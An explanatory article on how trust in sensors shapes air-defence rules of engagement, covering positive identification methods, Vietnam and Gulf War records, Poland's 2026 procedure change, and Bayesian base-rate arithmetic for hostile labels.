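# How trust in sensors and autonomous systems shapes rules of engagement for weapons

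## Rules of engagement and the decision to fire

Nearly every modern military has rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders that set when, where, how and against whom its forces may fire. A government usually issues them through its military commanders. In air defence, they often require more than an instrument reading. For example, a pilot may have to see an aircraft, by eye or through a camera, before shooting at it, even if the radar that found it performs well in trials.

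On 20 November 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a Swedish pilot in a Gripen fighter pursued an object over Poland that air defenders took for a Kh-101, a Russian cruise missile. NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany had cleared the pilot to shoot it down, provided the pilot identified it first. In very bad weather, the pilot could not make the object out by eye or with the aircraft's electro-optical cameras, and did not fire. Lieutenant General Ireneusz Nowak, the operational commander of Poland's armed forces, described the episode to a Polish newspaper, and Mediafax's *Pilotul suedez avea ordin să tragă, dar vremea a salvat racheta rusească* relayed the account.

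The defenders were tracking eleven suspicious objects that night, with an early-warning aircraft in the air and tracking data from Ukraine. Defence24's *A Russian drone over Poland* (2026) reported that Polish prosecutors later examined the wreckage of three Kh-101s, so the suspicion about the Gripen's target was very probably right. The missiles hurt no one. But if the object had been a light aircraft with a broken radio, the same condition would have saved the people in it.

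### Who writes the rules

The United States has published more about its system for setting rules of engagement than most countries. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, the Secretary of Defense approves a permanent baseline, the Standing Rules of Engagement, last updated in June 2005. The four-star commander for each region then adapts the baseline to that theatre. Lawyers, operations planners and often weapons experts draft a classified annex to the commander's orders, and the commander approves it. Each lower headquarters does the same within the limits set above it. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* quotes Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine levels at which commanders elaborate on the standing rules. Infantry soldiers receive the resulting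 rules on a pocket-sized card.

Aircrews normally find their rules of engagement in the special instructions of the air tasking order, the document that assigns their missions. These rules may forbid firing at a target beyond visual range (too far away for the pilot to recognise by eye) or across an international border, two examples given in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's air-defence doctrine, *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017).

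Where the baseline rules withhold a weapon or tactic, only the President, the Secretary or a regional commander can authorize it. Lower commanders can add limits, but they must report it to their superiors if they tighten rules that the Secretary approved. A pilot's rules can therefore be much stricter than Washington required. Alliances add a further complication because NATO members set the rules for their own national weapons, as LB.ua's *НАТО планує розширити повноваження головнокомандувача для збиття безпілотників* (2026) noted.

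### Self-defence and mission fire

US rules recognise two separate grounds for firing, and they ask different questions about the target.

A unit may respond in self-defence to a hostile act or to hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others whom those forces have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. A unit commander has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit. According to *Rules of Engagement*, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level of command may judge whether force is imminent from the facts they have at the time. They may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than a decisive response requires. Mission restrictions cannot remove a unit's right to self-defence, although a commander may limit self-defence by its individual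 members.

Mission fire is force that a unit uses to carry out its assigned task, and superiors may limit it for legal, political or tactical reasons. In war, it is usually based on a declaration that a force is hostile. Once the proper authority has made that declaration, US units may attack the force's members without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The decision to fire then depends on whether the target belongs to the hostile force, rather than on what it is doing, so sensors have to help identify it. A radar track that shows something diving at a ship is evidence of conduct, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a distant aircraft belongs to the enemy's air force.

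Having the authority to fire does not oblige anyone to fire. W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer who had helped write rules of engagement for more than a decade, gave an example in a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. During an exercise off Libya in 1981, US Navy fighters flew some 30 intercepts in one day against more than 100 Libyan aircraft, all of which, by his account, showed hostile intent. The Americans held their fire. The next day, two Libyan jets launched missiles at a pair of F-14 fighters, which shot both jets down. Other Libyan aircraft and a missile boat were then legitimate targets under the exercise rules, but the task force commander let them go.

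### Positive identification and weapons control

Before firing, a pilot or missile crew usually needs positive identification (PID), which means establishing that the object is a lawful target, with the certainty the rules require and by a means they accept. One such means is visual identification (VID), which is slow because somebody has to get close.

Until autumn 2026, Poland's peacetime procedure required fighter pilots to approach an intruder and look at it before firing. From 1 October, Charter 97's *Польша изменила правила сбивания воздушных целей* (2026) reported, the armed forces could rely on positive identification without this visual check. Interia's *Strzelanie do obiektów". Wojsko zmienia procedury dla pilotów* carried a statement by Cezary Tomczyk, the deputy defence minister, on what would count as positive identification. Several facts must point to the same conclusion: the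 direction from which the object crossed the border; agreement among different radars; a speed, height and path typical of a cruise missile or drone; and the lack of a correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer. Tomczyk added that a missing reply or an odd course could not by itself make an object hostile. Transponders fail, and jamming of satellite navigation can send a Polish or allied aircraft off course near the border.

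Air-defence forces also work under a weapons control status, an order that sets how much a crew must know before it fires. Under "weapons free" the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, including unidentified contacts. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Even under a "weapons hold" order, crews may fire in self-defence. On 4 January 1989 two Libyan MiG-23s closed on two F-14s from the carrier *John F. Kennedy*, and an officer on the carrier radioed a warning and the words "weapons hold". According to Parks, the call left the crews free to respond on their own judgement. The F-14s turned away five times, and each time the MiGs turned back towards them. The lead F-14 then opened fire, and the Americans shot down both MiGs.

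### From detection to firing

People and machines have to complete seven steps between the first radar echo and a missile launch: detect the object, track it, classify it, identify it, judge its intent, obtain authority to fire, and fire.

Sensors work best in the first steps, detection and tracking. A radar detects an object when its echo stands out from the background, and tracks it by joining successive echoes into a path. This gives the object's position, height, speed and heading, all physical quantities that radar can measure. Classifying the object is harder. Speed and flight path narrow the possibilities, but Defence24's *Reaction* (2025) traced NATO's peacetime demand for a visual check to the difficulty of classification, because a drone, a missile and a civilian paraglider can look much alike on radar.

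Identification means determining whose the object is. Radar can't measure allegiance, which depends on who owns the object and whose orders it follows, so defenders infer it from IFF replies, radar signatures that match a known type, flight plans, and where the object came from. Any of these can mislead. For example, a captured or borrowed aircraft would match a known type but be operated by a different side than its type suggests.

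Intent is even harder to infer from sensor data, since an attacker, a reconnaissance aircraft and a lost pilot can all produce the same track. Defenders often have to test intent by calling the aircraft on the radio, flying alongside it, signalling or manoeuvring more firmly, and watching how it responds. The five turns of the F-14s served the same purpose. Most of these methods don't work on a cruise missile, which cannot answer a radio call, so defenders have to rely mainly on its type and course.

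Authority to fire does not always lead to a shot. On 23 November 2026, three days after the Gripen's flight, Polish radar tracked a Russian drone across the border and the operational commander authorised a shot. The drone then turned east, and the military held its fire because a shoot-down might cause damage on the ground, Defence24 reported. Authority can also come before identification. Commanders at Uedem authorised the Swedish pilot in advance to fire on condition that the target was identified, which saved the time of asking again but left identification, the hardest step, to the pilot.

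### Tests, conditions and trust

A sensor's test record, its performance in a particular operation and people's trust in it are different things, though people arguing about rules of engagement often treat them as one. The test record shows how the device performed on a range, against targets the testers chose. Performance on a given night also depends on cloud, jamming, other traffic and enemy deception. The Gripen's cameras, for example, may have an excellent record, but they were no use in that weather. Trust is how far pilots, commanders and ministers will act on what the device shows, and it can be lower or higher than the device's performance justifies.

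Poland's new procedure shows how trust in a sensor reading can change separately from the sensor's accuracy. *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reported that Tomczyk justified the procedure by the threat, above all fast jet drones and cruise missiles that leave very little time to react. The statement also called for zones closed to flying and tighter control of civilian and friendly traffic. With fewer innocent aircraft in the sky, a radar reading is more likely to come from a threat, even though the radar is no more accurate.

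Visual identification needs the same scrutiny as sensor data. Parks recalled the Battle of Barking Creek in 1939, when British Spitfire pilots shot down British Hurricanes at close range. False radar returns had turned an expected three intruders into 30, and the pilots mistook the Hurricanes for the German Messerschmitts they had been told to expect. The false returns had shaped what the pilots saw, so a visual check may not always be independent of the instruments.

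### Four pressures on the rules

Trust is one of several factors that make rules of engagement more cautious or more permissive, along with the law, the risk to civilians, and governments' wish to control escalation.

Commanders may set stricter limits on firing than international law requires. A squadron leader can order crews to hold fire until the enemy shoots, even where the law would let them fire first in self-defence, and the order binds them. US rules still required visual identification of enemy fighters over North Vietnam after Washington had authorised pilots to engage them. Parks explained that aircraft carrying foreign diplomats flew in and out of the country and that many other American jets were flying over Hanoi and Haiphong. The harm from one mistaken shot would have justified the rule even if the radar had been better.

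Concern for civilians can lead commanders to set equipment requirements for an attack. For the 1986 air strike on Libya, a US Air Force headquarters ordered F-111 crews not to bomb unless all their target-acquisition systems were working, and several crews did not bomb. One flew the long route to Tripoli, found the target and passed over it without bombing while trying to restore a backup system. Parks thought the order was a mistake because the crews could have bombed accurately without the backups. The objection is strong where a backup adds nothing to accuracy, but the headquarters was presumably concerned that a primary system might fail over a city.

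Political control has become the most openly disputed of the four. On 2 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the operation against Iran. Human Rights Watch replied the same day, in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), that such rules must always comply with the laws of war. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) argued more broadly that ROE tie a decision to fire to strategy and to managing escalation. In June a memo from Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reminded commanders of their duty to protect civilians; a spokesman called it a general reminder, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). In Europe, governments agreed to let the NATO fighters that patrol the Baltic states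 destroy threats as well as escort them, as Babel's *NATO fighters will be able to shoot down air targets* reported in July.

Hegseth's complaint has historical support. In Beirut in 1983, Marine sentries with contradictory rules hesitated as a truck bomb approached their barracks. The opposite failure has also happened, as in Somalia ten years later, when a US soldier killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, then claimed to have been firing a warning shot that the rules permitted.

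### What outsiders can know

Most current rules of engagement are secret. The Pentagon classifies the US standing rules, including the enclosures on air, sea and land operations, except for some general sections such as the one on self-defence. Evidence about how rules treat sensors therefore comes from official inquiries, doctrine, legal handbooks, declassified old rules and the press. Inquiries tend to follow disasters, so they over-represent failure. Doctrine lists what rules may contain but doesn't show what orders a particular crew had.

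Press reports disagree on whether a radar reading alone is enough to authorise a shot under Poland's new procedure. Kyiv Independent's *Poland to ease rules for shooting down drones, missiles entering from Russia*, relaying a Polish broadcaster, reported that it would be. Tomczyk said in a written statement that several indications were needed together, and Rzeczpospolita's *Dron wleci do Polski?* gave the minister's own example of a radar reading combined with entry into a closed zone and information from Ukraine. The minister's version deserves more weight than a broadcaster's paraphrase, but none of these outlets printed the order itself.

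## How aircraft are identified and when pilots may skip the visual check

Under the Polish procedure of October 2026, a combination of indications can replace the pilot's visual check of the target. Air forces have worked on such combinations since the 1960s, when fighters began to carry missiles that could reach aircraft their crews could not see. US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine distinguishes positive identification, based on evidence such as an aircraft's appearance, radar signature or place of take-off, from procedural identification, based on whether the aircraft is obeying airspace rules.

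### Six ways to identify an aircraft

Identification friend or foe (IFF) dates from early in the Second World War. A correct reply from an aircraft's transponder is strong evidence that it is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), a study by a former US Air Force navigator, adds that the aircraft may have battle damage or a wrongly loaded code.

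An enemy who captured a working transponder with valid codes could pass as a friend until the codes changed. Frequent changes shorten that period, but they also give friendly crews more chances to load the wrong code. An enemy who learns to send the queries can use the replies to find aircraft to shoot at, as the United States did against North Vietnam.

Airspace procedures let controllers identify an aircraft without a reply from it. Planners assign friendly aircraft their routes, altitudes, headings and times, and controllers compare each radar track with the plan. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, controllers assume that an aircraft following the rules is friendly, and may assume that one breaking them is hostile if nothing else identifies it. A friendly aircraft can therefore look hostile if its crew is lost, if it is damaged and taking the shortest way home, or if its unit missed the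 latest change to the plan. Headquarters change these plans often in heavy fighting.

The Joint Chiefs warn that hostile aircraft may also fly through friendly corridors, and they tell planners to set aside areas where controllers can check returning strike formations for enemy aircraft. Civil air routes, by contrast, stay open to civilian aircraft, including those of the enemy country, until the responsible authority closes them and notifies pilots, so an enemy airliner on such a route may be allowed to be there.

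Controllers sometimes extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which the Joint Chiefs liken to "guilt by association". This saves time when many tracks appear at once, but it can lead controllers to label an enemy as friendly because it has slipped in beside a friendly formation, or a friendly aircraft as hostile because it is chasing an enemy.

Identifying an aircraft by its point of origin depends on an unbroken radar track. If controllers watch an aircraft leave an enemy air base and never lose it, they have good reason to call it hostile. The inference fails if the track breaks, or if two tracks cross and controllers confuse them. It is also weak where military and civilian aircraft share an airfield. Pilots can defeat this method by flying low, because the curve of the earth hides low aircraft from distant ground radars. By Stillion's figures, a ground radar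 with its antenna 10 metres up can follow an aircraft at 33,000 feet out to 220 nautical miles (about 405 km), but one at 500 feet only out to 28 nautical miles (about 50 km).

Crews can identify an aircraft from its electronic emissions. Receivers record features of its radar signal, and an operator or a computer matches them against a library of known radars. A match gives the type of radar, from which the crew infers the type of aircraft and then its owner. This does not work when the aircraft's radar is off. Militaries also keep some radar settings, known as wartime reserve modes, out of use until fighting starts, so that the enemy's library will not contain them. Friendly transmitters can go unrecognised too, and the Joint Chiefs noted that this had led forces to attack friendly units by mistake during intense attacks on enemy air defences.

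Non-cooperative target recognition (NCTR) uses the radar echo, so the target does not have to transmit anything. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-15 fighter. The spinning compressor or turbine blades of a jet engine alter the echo in a pattern that depends on the engine's design. The radar compares the pattern with stored data on friendly and enemy aircraft to identify the likely type. This works only if the radar beam reaches the blades, so a target seen from the side may give no reading. Pilots can try to avoid identification by keeping their engines out of view. NCTR also cannot distinguish between two air forces that fly the same aircraft. In 1991, France was fighting against Iraq and both countries had French-built Mirage F1s, so even a perfect reading would not have shown which side an F1 was on.

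A pilot who gets close enough can see an aircraft's shape, markings and behaviour, and can sometimes tell its nationality. Darkness, cloud and distance all limit this. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005) reproduces data showing that pilots can see large fighters from farther away than small ones. A camera extends the range. In the 1970s the US Air Force fitted some F-4E fighters with a stabilised telescope and television camera that could automatically point at whatever the radar was tracking. According to Stillion, it let crews identify large aircraft at 50 to 80 nautical miles and fighters at 10 or more. Cloud still blocks a camera, as the Gripen pilot found over Poland. Visual identification is also harder when an enemy approaches out of the sun or flies a type that the defenders also use.

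### Why two indications

The methods fail for different reasons, so a second one can catch an error in the first. This mattered in the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Stillion counted more than 1,300 coalition combat missions into Iraqi airspace on the first day, against just over 100 Iraqi fighter sorties. If coalition IFF worked 95 per cent of the time, which Stillion assumed for illustration, it would have failed about 75 times that day and about 40 times on the fourth day, when Iraq flew only 25 combat sorties. An aircraft that did not answer IFF on the fourth day would therefore have been more likely to be a friend than an enemy.

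An NCTR reading would have cleared most of those friendly aircraft, because a broken transponder does not change an aircraft's engines. Two checks are independent if whatever misleads one does not also mislead the other, and the chance that both are wrong depends heavily on this independence. Two radars that agree on a track give good evidence that an object is there and how fast it is moving, but they add little about who owns it.

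Poland published four indications, but by this standard they look less than fully independent. All except the missing IFF reply come from radar tracks, so an error in the track would affect the other three. Those three still help answer different questions, since where an object crossed the border is evidence of its origin and its speed is evidence of its type. Information from Ukraine, which the Polish minister also mentioned, is valuable because it can come from people and sensors outside the Polish radar network.

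### Vietnam

American designers in the 1950s expected radar-guided missiles to defend cities and fleets against Soviet bombers. They assumed that the bombers would fly high and manoeuvre little, and that controllers would know where friendly aircraft were, so fighters could fire from 10 nautical miles or more. Over North Vietnam, American crews met small, agile MiG fighters at medium and low altitude, often beyond the useful range of ground and ship radars. On a typical day, a few MiGs flew among hundreds of American aircraft.

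Rules of engagement required visual identification at some times and places. Stillion found that unreliable IFF in the 1960s had already made crews extremely reluctant to fire without seeing the target, and that the rules reinforced this reluctance.

Higby, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who thought the service had spent too much on long-range air combat, compiled the combat record of radar-guided missiles. Nearly all were versions of the American Sparrow.

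| Campaign | Radar missiles fired | Kills | Shots beyond visual range | Kills beyond visual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Vietnam, 1965–68 | 321 | 26 | 33 | 0 |
| United States, Vietnam, 1971–73 | 276 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Israel, 1973 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Israel, Lebanon, 1982 | 23 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| United States, Gulf War, 1991 | 88 | 24 | at most 59 | 5 to 16 |

By Higby's count, American crews shot down 190 aircraft in the two Vietnam campaigns, only two of them from beyond visual range. Crews fired about nine in ten radar missiles within sight of the target, which gave up the main advantage of a weapon bought to hit distant bombers. Higby put the success rate of long-range shots up to 1982 at 6.6 per cent, but that figure is based on 61 shots, the total for Vietnam alone. The four rows of Higby's table add up to 70 shots, which makes the rate 5.7 per cent.

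The missiles performed poorly at any distance, and reliability problems and manoeuvring targets explain more of these results than the visual rule does. Stillion reported that pre-war tests had led the services to expect a 71 per cent success rate for the Sparrow and 65 per cent for the heat-seeking Sidewinder. Between 1965 and 1968 they achieved 8 and 15 per cent. The visual rule hardly restricted the Sidewinder, a short-range weapon, yet it fell almost as far below its test results as the Sparrow did. At the Sparrow's overall success rate, the 33 long-range shots in the first campaign would have produced only two or three kills, even if distance had added no difficulty.

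American F-4 crews rarely fired missiles from beyond visual range, but MiG pilots had to allow for the possibility. Stillion judged that the F-4's ability to do so changed North Vietnamese tactics and made the MiG pilots less effective.

### Reading the enemy's IFF

The most direct American answer to the identification problem came from captured equipment. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel shot down Soviet-built MiGs and recovered their IFF transponders. In 1968 the US Air Force began a programme called Combat Tree to build a device that could read the replies from such transponders, and by 1971 it had fitted the device to some F-4Ds.

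In passive mode, Combat Tree listened for the replies that MiGs sent to their own ground radars, so the F-4 did not have to transmit. In active mode, it sent a query that made the MiG's transponder answer. Either way, the crew got positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy, whereas American IFF could only fail to confirm that it was a friend. Stillion gave its range as up to 60 nautical miles, three times the distance at which the F-4's radar could detect a MiG. Switching off the transponders would have countered Combat Tree, but North Vietnamese controllers would then have found it harder to tell their own aircraft apart.

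Both American long-range kills of the war came in the later campaign, after Combat Tree had entered service. Higby cautioned, based on interviews with the pilot Steve Ritchie, that there is a slight possibility that one of the two aircraft shot down was an American F-4E. The share of radar missiles fired from beyond visual range stayed at about a tenth in both campaigns. Only some aircraft carried Combat Tree, and identifying one contact as a MiG did not rule out friendly aircraft nearby.

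EC-121 radar aircraft eventually received similar equipment and could query MiGs at up to 175 miles, according to Stillion. But their mission crews generally numbered only five, and their communications were not good enough to reliably pass what they learned to the fighters.

The record between Vietnam and 1991 is harder to interpret. Stillion credited Iranian F-14 crews with 62 kills using the long-range Phoenix missile during the 1980s war with Iraq, relying on published interviews with Iranian airmen. Higby left that war out for lack of reliable data. Stillion's charts of long-range kills sort them by missile type, so a Phoenix kill at close range would count as long-range. The charts are therefore better evidence that air forces adopted such missiles than of how often pilots fired without seeing the target.

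### The Gulf War of 1991

By 1991 the United States had the E-3 Sentry, a large radar aircraft that carried 13 to 19 controllers and other specialists. Three E-3s flew continuous orbits over Saudi Arabia and a fourth over Turkey. Stillion estimated that they could detect aircraft on their take-off runs at about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases and track anything above 5,000 feet almost anywhere in the country. An aircraft's point of origin had been a weak clue to its identity in Vietnam, but this coverage made it a strong one.

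Coalition rules let a pilot fire without further identification at an aircraft that an E-3 crew had declared hostile. Otherwise, two independent sources had to identify the aircraft. Only the Air Force's F-15C could meet that test alone, because it carried both NCTR and equipment for sending IFF queries. Higby described a stricter practice, in which only F-15Cs were cleared to fire beyond visual range.

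Stillion used detailed interviews with the pilots to examine 33 successful engagements against fixed-wing aircraft. In 27 of them, radar aircraft supplied the target's position and identity before the fighters detected it. The radar aircraft did so at an average distance of more than 70 nautical miles, while the fighters' own radars detected targets at about 42. Sixteen of the 33 engagements (48 per cent) took place beyond visual range.

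Higby found the same number, 16, in the official US survey of the air war but was less sure what it meant. The survey counted 41 American kills, including helicopters. Pilots had visually identified 24 of the targets and another had crashed, which left 16 without visual identification. But the survey's wording left open the possibility that some of these pilots had missed at long range and scored with a later missile at close range. Higby accepted five kills as certain to have been made from beyond sight, at distances from 8.5 to 16 nautical miles. The share of kills from beyond sight was therefore between 12 and 48 per cent, depending on the definition and the list of kills, compared with one per cent in Vietnam.

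The Sparrow had also improved. Stillion reported that 22 of 28 fired in the long-range engagements hit their target or its debris, but the interviews behind that figure covered only engagements that ended in a kill. Across all Air Force launches, 34 of 67 hit, or 51 per cent. Higby counted 23 kills from the same 67 shots. Part of the gap is probably because two missiles can hit the same aircraft.

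Navy and Marine crews had less freedom to shoot. *Naval Aviation* (1993), an audit by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the F-14 and F/A-18 lacked systems to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones beyond visual range. Their pilots had to ask command aircraft whether a contact was hostile. Navy officials believed this took too long and let several Iraqi aircraft escape. They had a reason to stress the problem, because the Navy was then considering a new identification system, but the procedure would clearly cause some delay. Stillion credited F/A-18s with NCTR as well, but the GAO audit was done closer to the events. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, commanders also kept F-14s off the best patrol stations because of their limited ability to identify aircraft.

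Some critics alleged that strict identification requirements had let an Iraqi fighter go, and that it later shot down an American jet. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (1993) reported both this allegation and the Pentagon's reply that a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet. Stillion's later study lists an F/A-18 lost on the opening night to a missile from an Iraqi MiG-25. This supports the critics' account of what destroyed the jet, but it does not settle whether anyone had a valid chance to shoot the MiG first.

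Stillion recorded no case of one coalition aircraft shooting down another, despite the crowded sky. Caution may have lost the coalition some kills and possibly one aircraft, but it probably also helped prevent an unknown number of losses.

The 1991 arrangements would be harder to repeat against a stronger air force. Higby argued that long-range combat had worked "best in situations it is needed least": the coalition had overwhelming numbers, Iraq could not drive off the E-3 radar aircraft, and Iraqi pilots took no evasive action when a radar locked on to them. The Joint Chiefs advise keeping radar aircraft out of reach of enemy surface-to-air missiles. Against an enemy with longer-range missiles, they would have to orbit farther back, where they would have a poorer view of enemy runways and weaker evidence about where each aircraft came from.

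### How well pilots see

Stillion used a 1990 study by a US Navy medical laboratory to describe how pilots search the sky. Sharp central vision covers a cone only about two degrees wide. If a pilot is scanning an area 90 degrees across and 20 degrees high, each glance has about a 1 in 450 chance of landing on an aircraft seven nautical miles away, even if the aircraft is large enough to see. The chance is about 1 in 110 at three miles and about 1 in 5 at two miles, where less sensitive peripheral vision begins to help. Allowing for the pilot's other tasks, the cumulative chance of spotting an approaching aircraft stays below one half until the aircraft is between 1.9 and 2.8 nautical miles away.

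Pilots can see a fighter at 10 miles or more in good conditions if they know where to look. They usually learn this from a radar or a controller, so they may arrive already expecting an enemy, as at Barking Creek.

These figures measure whether a pilot notices an aircraft, not whether the pilot identifies it correctly. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

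Post-war records show how wrong observers in air combat can be about what they saw. Stillion compared pilots' claims with actual losses. British fighter pilots claimed 499 German aircraft during the Battle of France in May 1940, but German records show 299 lost to the British and French together. In the Korean War, between December 1950 and July 1951, American F-86 pilots claimed 45 victories over Russian MiG-15s, but the Russians lost 19. The Russians claimed 37 victories but had shot down 14 aircraft.

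These errors concern whether a target was destroyed, so they do not give a rate of mistaken identity. But they come from the same conditions, in which a pilot has a few seconds to observe at high speed while watching for other threats. Both sides in Korea sincerely believed they were winning easily.

### The argument over the visual check

Opponents of requiring visual identification argue that it takes away range and time. The Sparrow missiles used in Vietnam had a maximum range of about 20 nautical miles, and those used in the 1991 Gulf War could reach over 30. A pilot who must see the target before firing may give up most of that distance. Stillion described an encounter on the first day of the 1991 war in which two MiG-21s flew head-on at an American F/A-18 formation at a combined speed of 1,200 knots, closing a nautical mile every three seconds. A warning at 15 miles gave the Americans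 45 seconds before the aircraft met, and they shot down both MiGs within 20 seconds. If they had first seen the MiGs at two miles, they would have had six seconds.

Surprise also matters a great deal. A US Air Force analysis of 112 engagements in Vietnam found that 80 per cent of the aircrew shot down had not known an attack was coming. A fighter that closes to look at a target may be seen by the target or its escorts. Stillion expected that close combat with modern heat-seeking missiles, which a pilot can aim by looking through a helmet sight, would end with both aircraft shot down about half the time, and that the kill ratio would be near one to one.

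A strict identification rule also places a greater burden on the larger air force. On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi pilot could assume that almost any aircraft was hostile because Iraq had so few of its own in the air. Coalition pilots had to distinguish enemy aircraft from more than a thousand friendly ones. The larger air force can usually bear this burden more easily, however.

Supporters of the rule also cite the crowded sky. Where enemies are few, most unidentified aircraft will be friendly or neutral, and even a small IFF fault rate makes many of them look suspect. The problem is worse when both sides use similar equipment. *Avoiding Fratricide* warned that future enemies might use weapons similar or identical to those of the United States and its allies, and the Joint Chiefs make the same point about small drones, many of which carry no IFF.

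Long-range shots are also less effective than their range suggests. To guide a Sparrow missile, a pilot had to keep the fighter's nose and radar pointed at the target, which could set off a warning in the target's cockpit. Higby cited a January 1999 encounter over southern Iraq in which American F-15s and F-14s fired six radar-guided missiles at two MiG-25s and all six missed. When missiles perform this poorly, requiring visual identification before firing sacrifices few kills, but this argument for waiting weakens as missiles improve.

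*Avoiding Fratricide* describes the choice of rules as a balance between two errors, calling a friend hostile and calling an enemy friendly. Tightening the rules at first reduces total losses because fewer friends die by mistake, but past some point losses rise again because more enemies survive to attack. The study illustrates this with a curve that is not based on combat data, so the curve cannot show where that point lies. It also leaves out the damage that friendly fire does to morale and to relations between allies, which, according to the study, could outweigh the direct losses.

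US doctrine gives the decision to the commander, who weighs confidence in the identification against the harm a mistake would do. The Joint Chiefs' example is a simultaneous attack by many aircraft and cruise missiles, some of which may carry weapons of mass destruction. In that case, the commander may accept less certain identification, and a higher risk of shooting down friendly aircraft, to keep any missile from getting through.

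## Why a reliable sensor may still not justify firing

A commander who accepts a less certain identification during a missile attack has weighed both the likelihood that the target is hostile and the harm each kind of mistake would do. Simple arithmetic can describe that choice and show how a sensor with a 1 per cent error rate can be wrong about most of the objects it labels hostile.

### When hostile objects are rare

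In a hypothetical example, a radar network is tracking 1,000 objects, of which 5 are hostile. A sensor labels 99 per cent of hostile objects "hostile" and wrongly gives the same label to 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it will label 4.95 hostile objects and 9.95 others "hostile", so only about 33 per cent of those labels are right. If 500 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, the same sensor will on average label 495 hostile objects and 5 others "hostile", and 99 per cent of those labels are right.

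The share of tracked objects that are in fact hostile is the base rate. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the base rate with the sensor's error rates. The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the sensor is to give the label to a hostile object than to a harmless one. Here it is 99 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 99. Before the label, the odds that an object is hostile are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Multiplying them by 99 gives odds of 99 to 199 after the label, a probability of 33 per cent.

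Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranged the rule to calculate how strong evidence has to be. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a label is right half the time only if its likelihood ratio is 99, and right 90 per cent of the time only if the ratio is 891. Pollanen was writing about the scores that American courts use to predict violent reoffending, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no label. In the example with 5 hostile objects, a label would need a ratio of about 3,800 to be right 95 per cent of the time. Pollanen also proved that recalibration does not help, because rescaling a tool's scores so that its stated probabilities match actual outcomes does not make it better at telling the two groups apart.

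The probability on an operator's screen can be badly wrong for the same reason. Developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects. If such a classifier shows a 99 per cent probability that an object is hostile, but only 5 in every 1,000 objects in the sky are hostile, the correct figure is 33 per cent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula for this conversion. The formula assumes that hostile and harmless objects each look as they did in training and that only their proportions have changed.

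Real base rates can be far lower than 5 in 1,000. In 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. If the illustrative sensor had judged each missile and each sortie once, it would have labelled about 9 missiles and 410 friendly flights as hostile, and only 2 per cent of those labels would have been right.

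Patriot's actual error rate was clearly much lower, but it had many chances to make an error on each flight. The board estimated that the about 60 batteries in the field could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to occur. Batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, when the base rate would have been much higher.

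Few people account for base rates without help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the well-known example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women tested have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Physicians often estimate 80 per cent instead.

The closed zones that Poland's defence ministry wanted alongside its new firing procedure would raise the base rate. If such a zone removed nine-tenths of the 995 harmless objects in the example, 83 per cent of the sensor's labels would be right, up from 33 per cent.

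### Adding another check

Suppose the rules require a second sensor, with the same error rates, to agree before anyone fires. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, both sensors will label about 4.9 hostile objects and 0.1 harmless ones as hostile, so they are right 98 per cent of the time when they agree on that label. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both will label about 5 harmless objects as hostile along with the 4.9 hostile ones, and they are right only about 50 per cent of the time.

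| Hostile objects per 1,000 | One sensor | Two sensors, independent errors | Two sensors, half of false alarms repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 98% | 50% |
| 50 | 84% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 500 | 99% | 99.99% | 99.5% |

*Share of "hostile" labels that are right (illustrative).*

When two sensors make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two sensors with a ratio of 99 each give a combined ratio of 9,801. A second sensor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms adds very little. Among the objects the first sensor labelled hostile, the second also labels as hostile 99 per cent of the truly hostile ones and 50 per cent of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 2.

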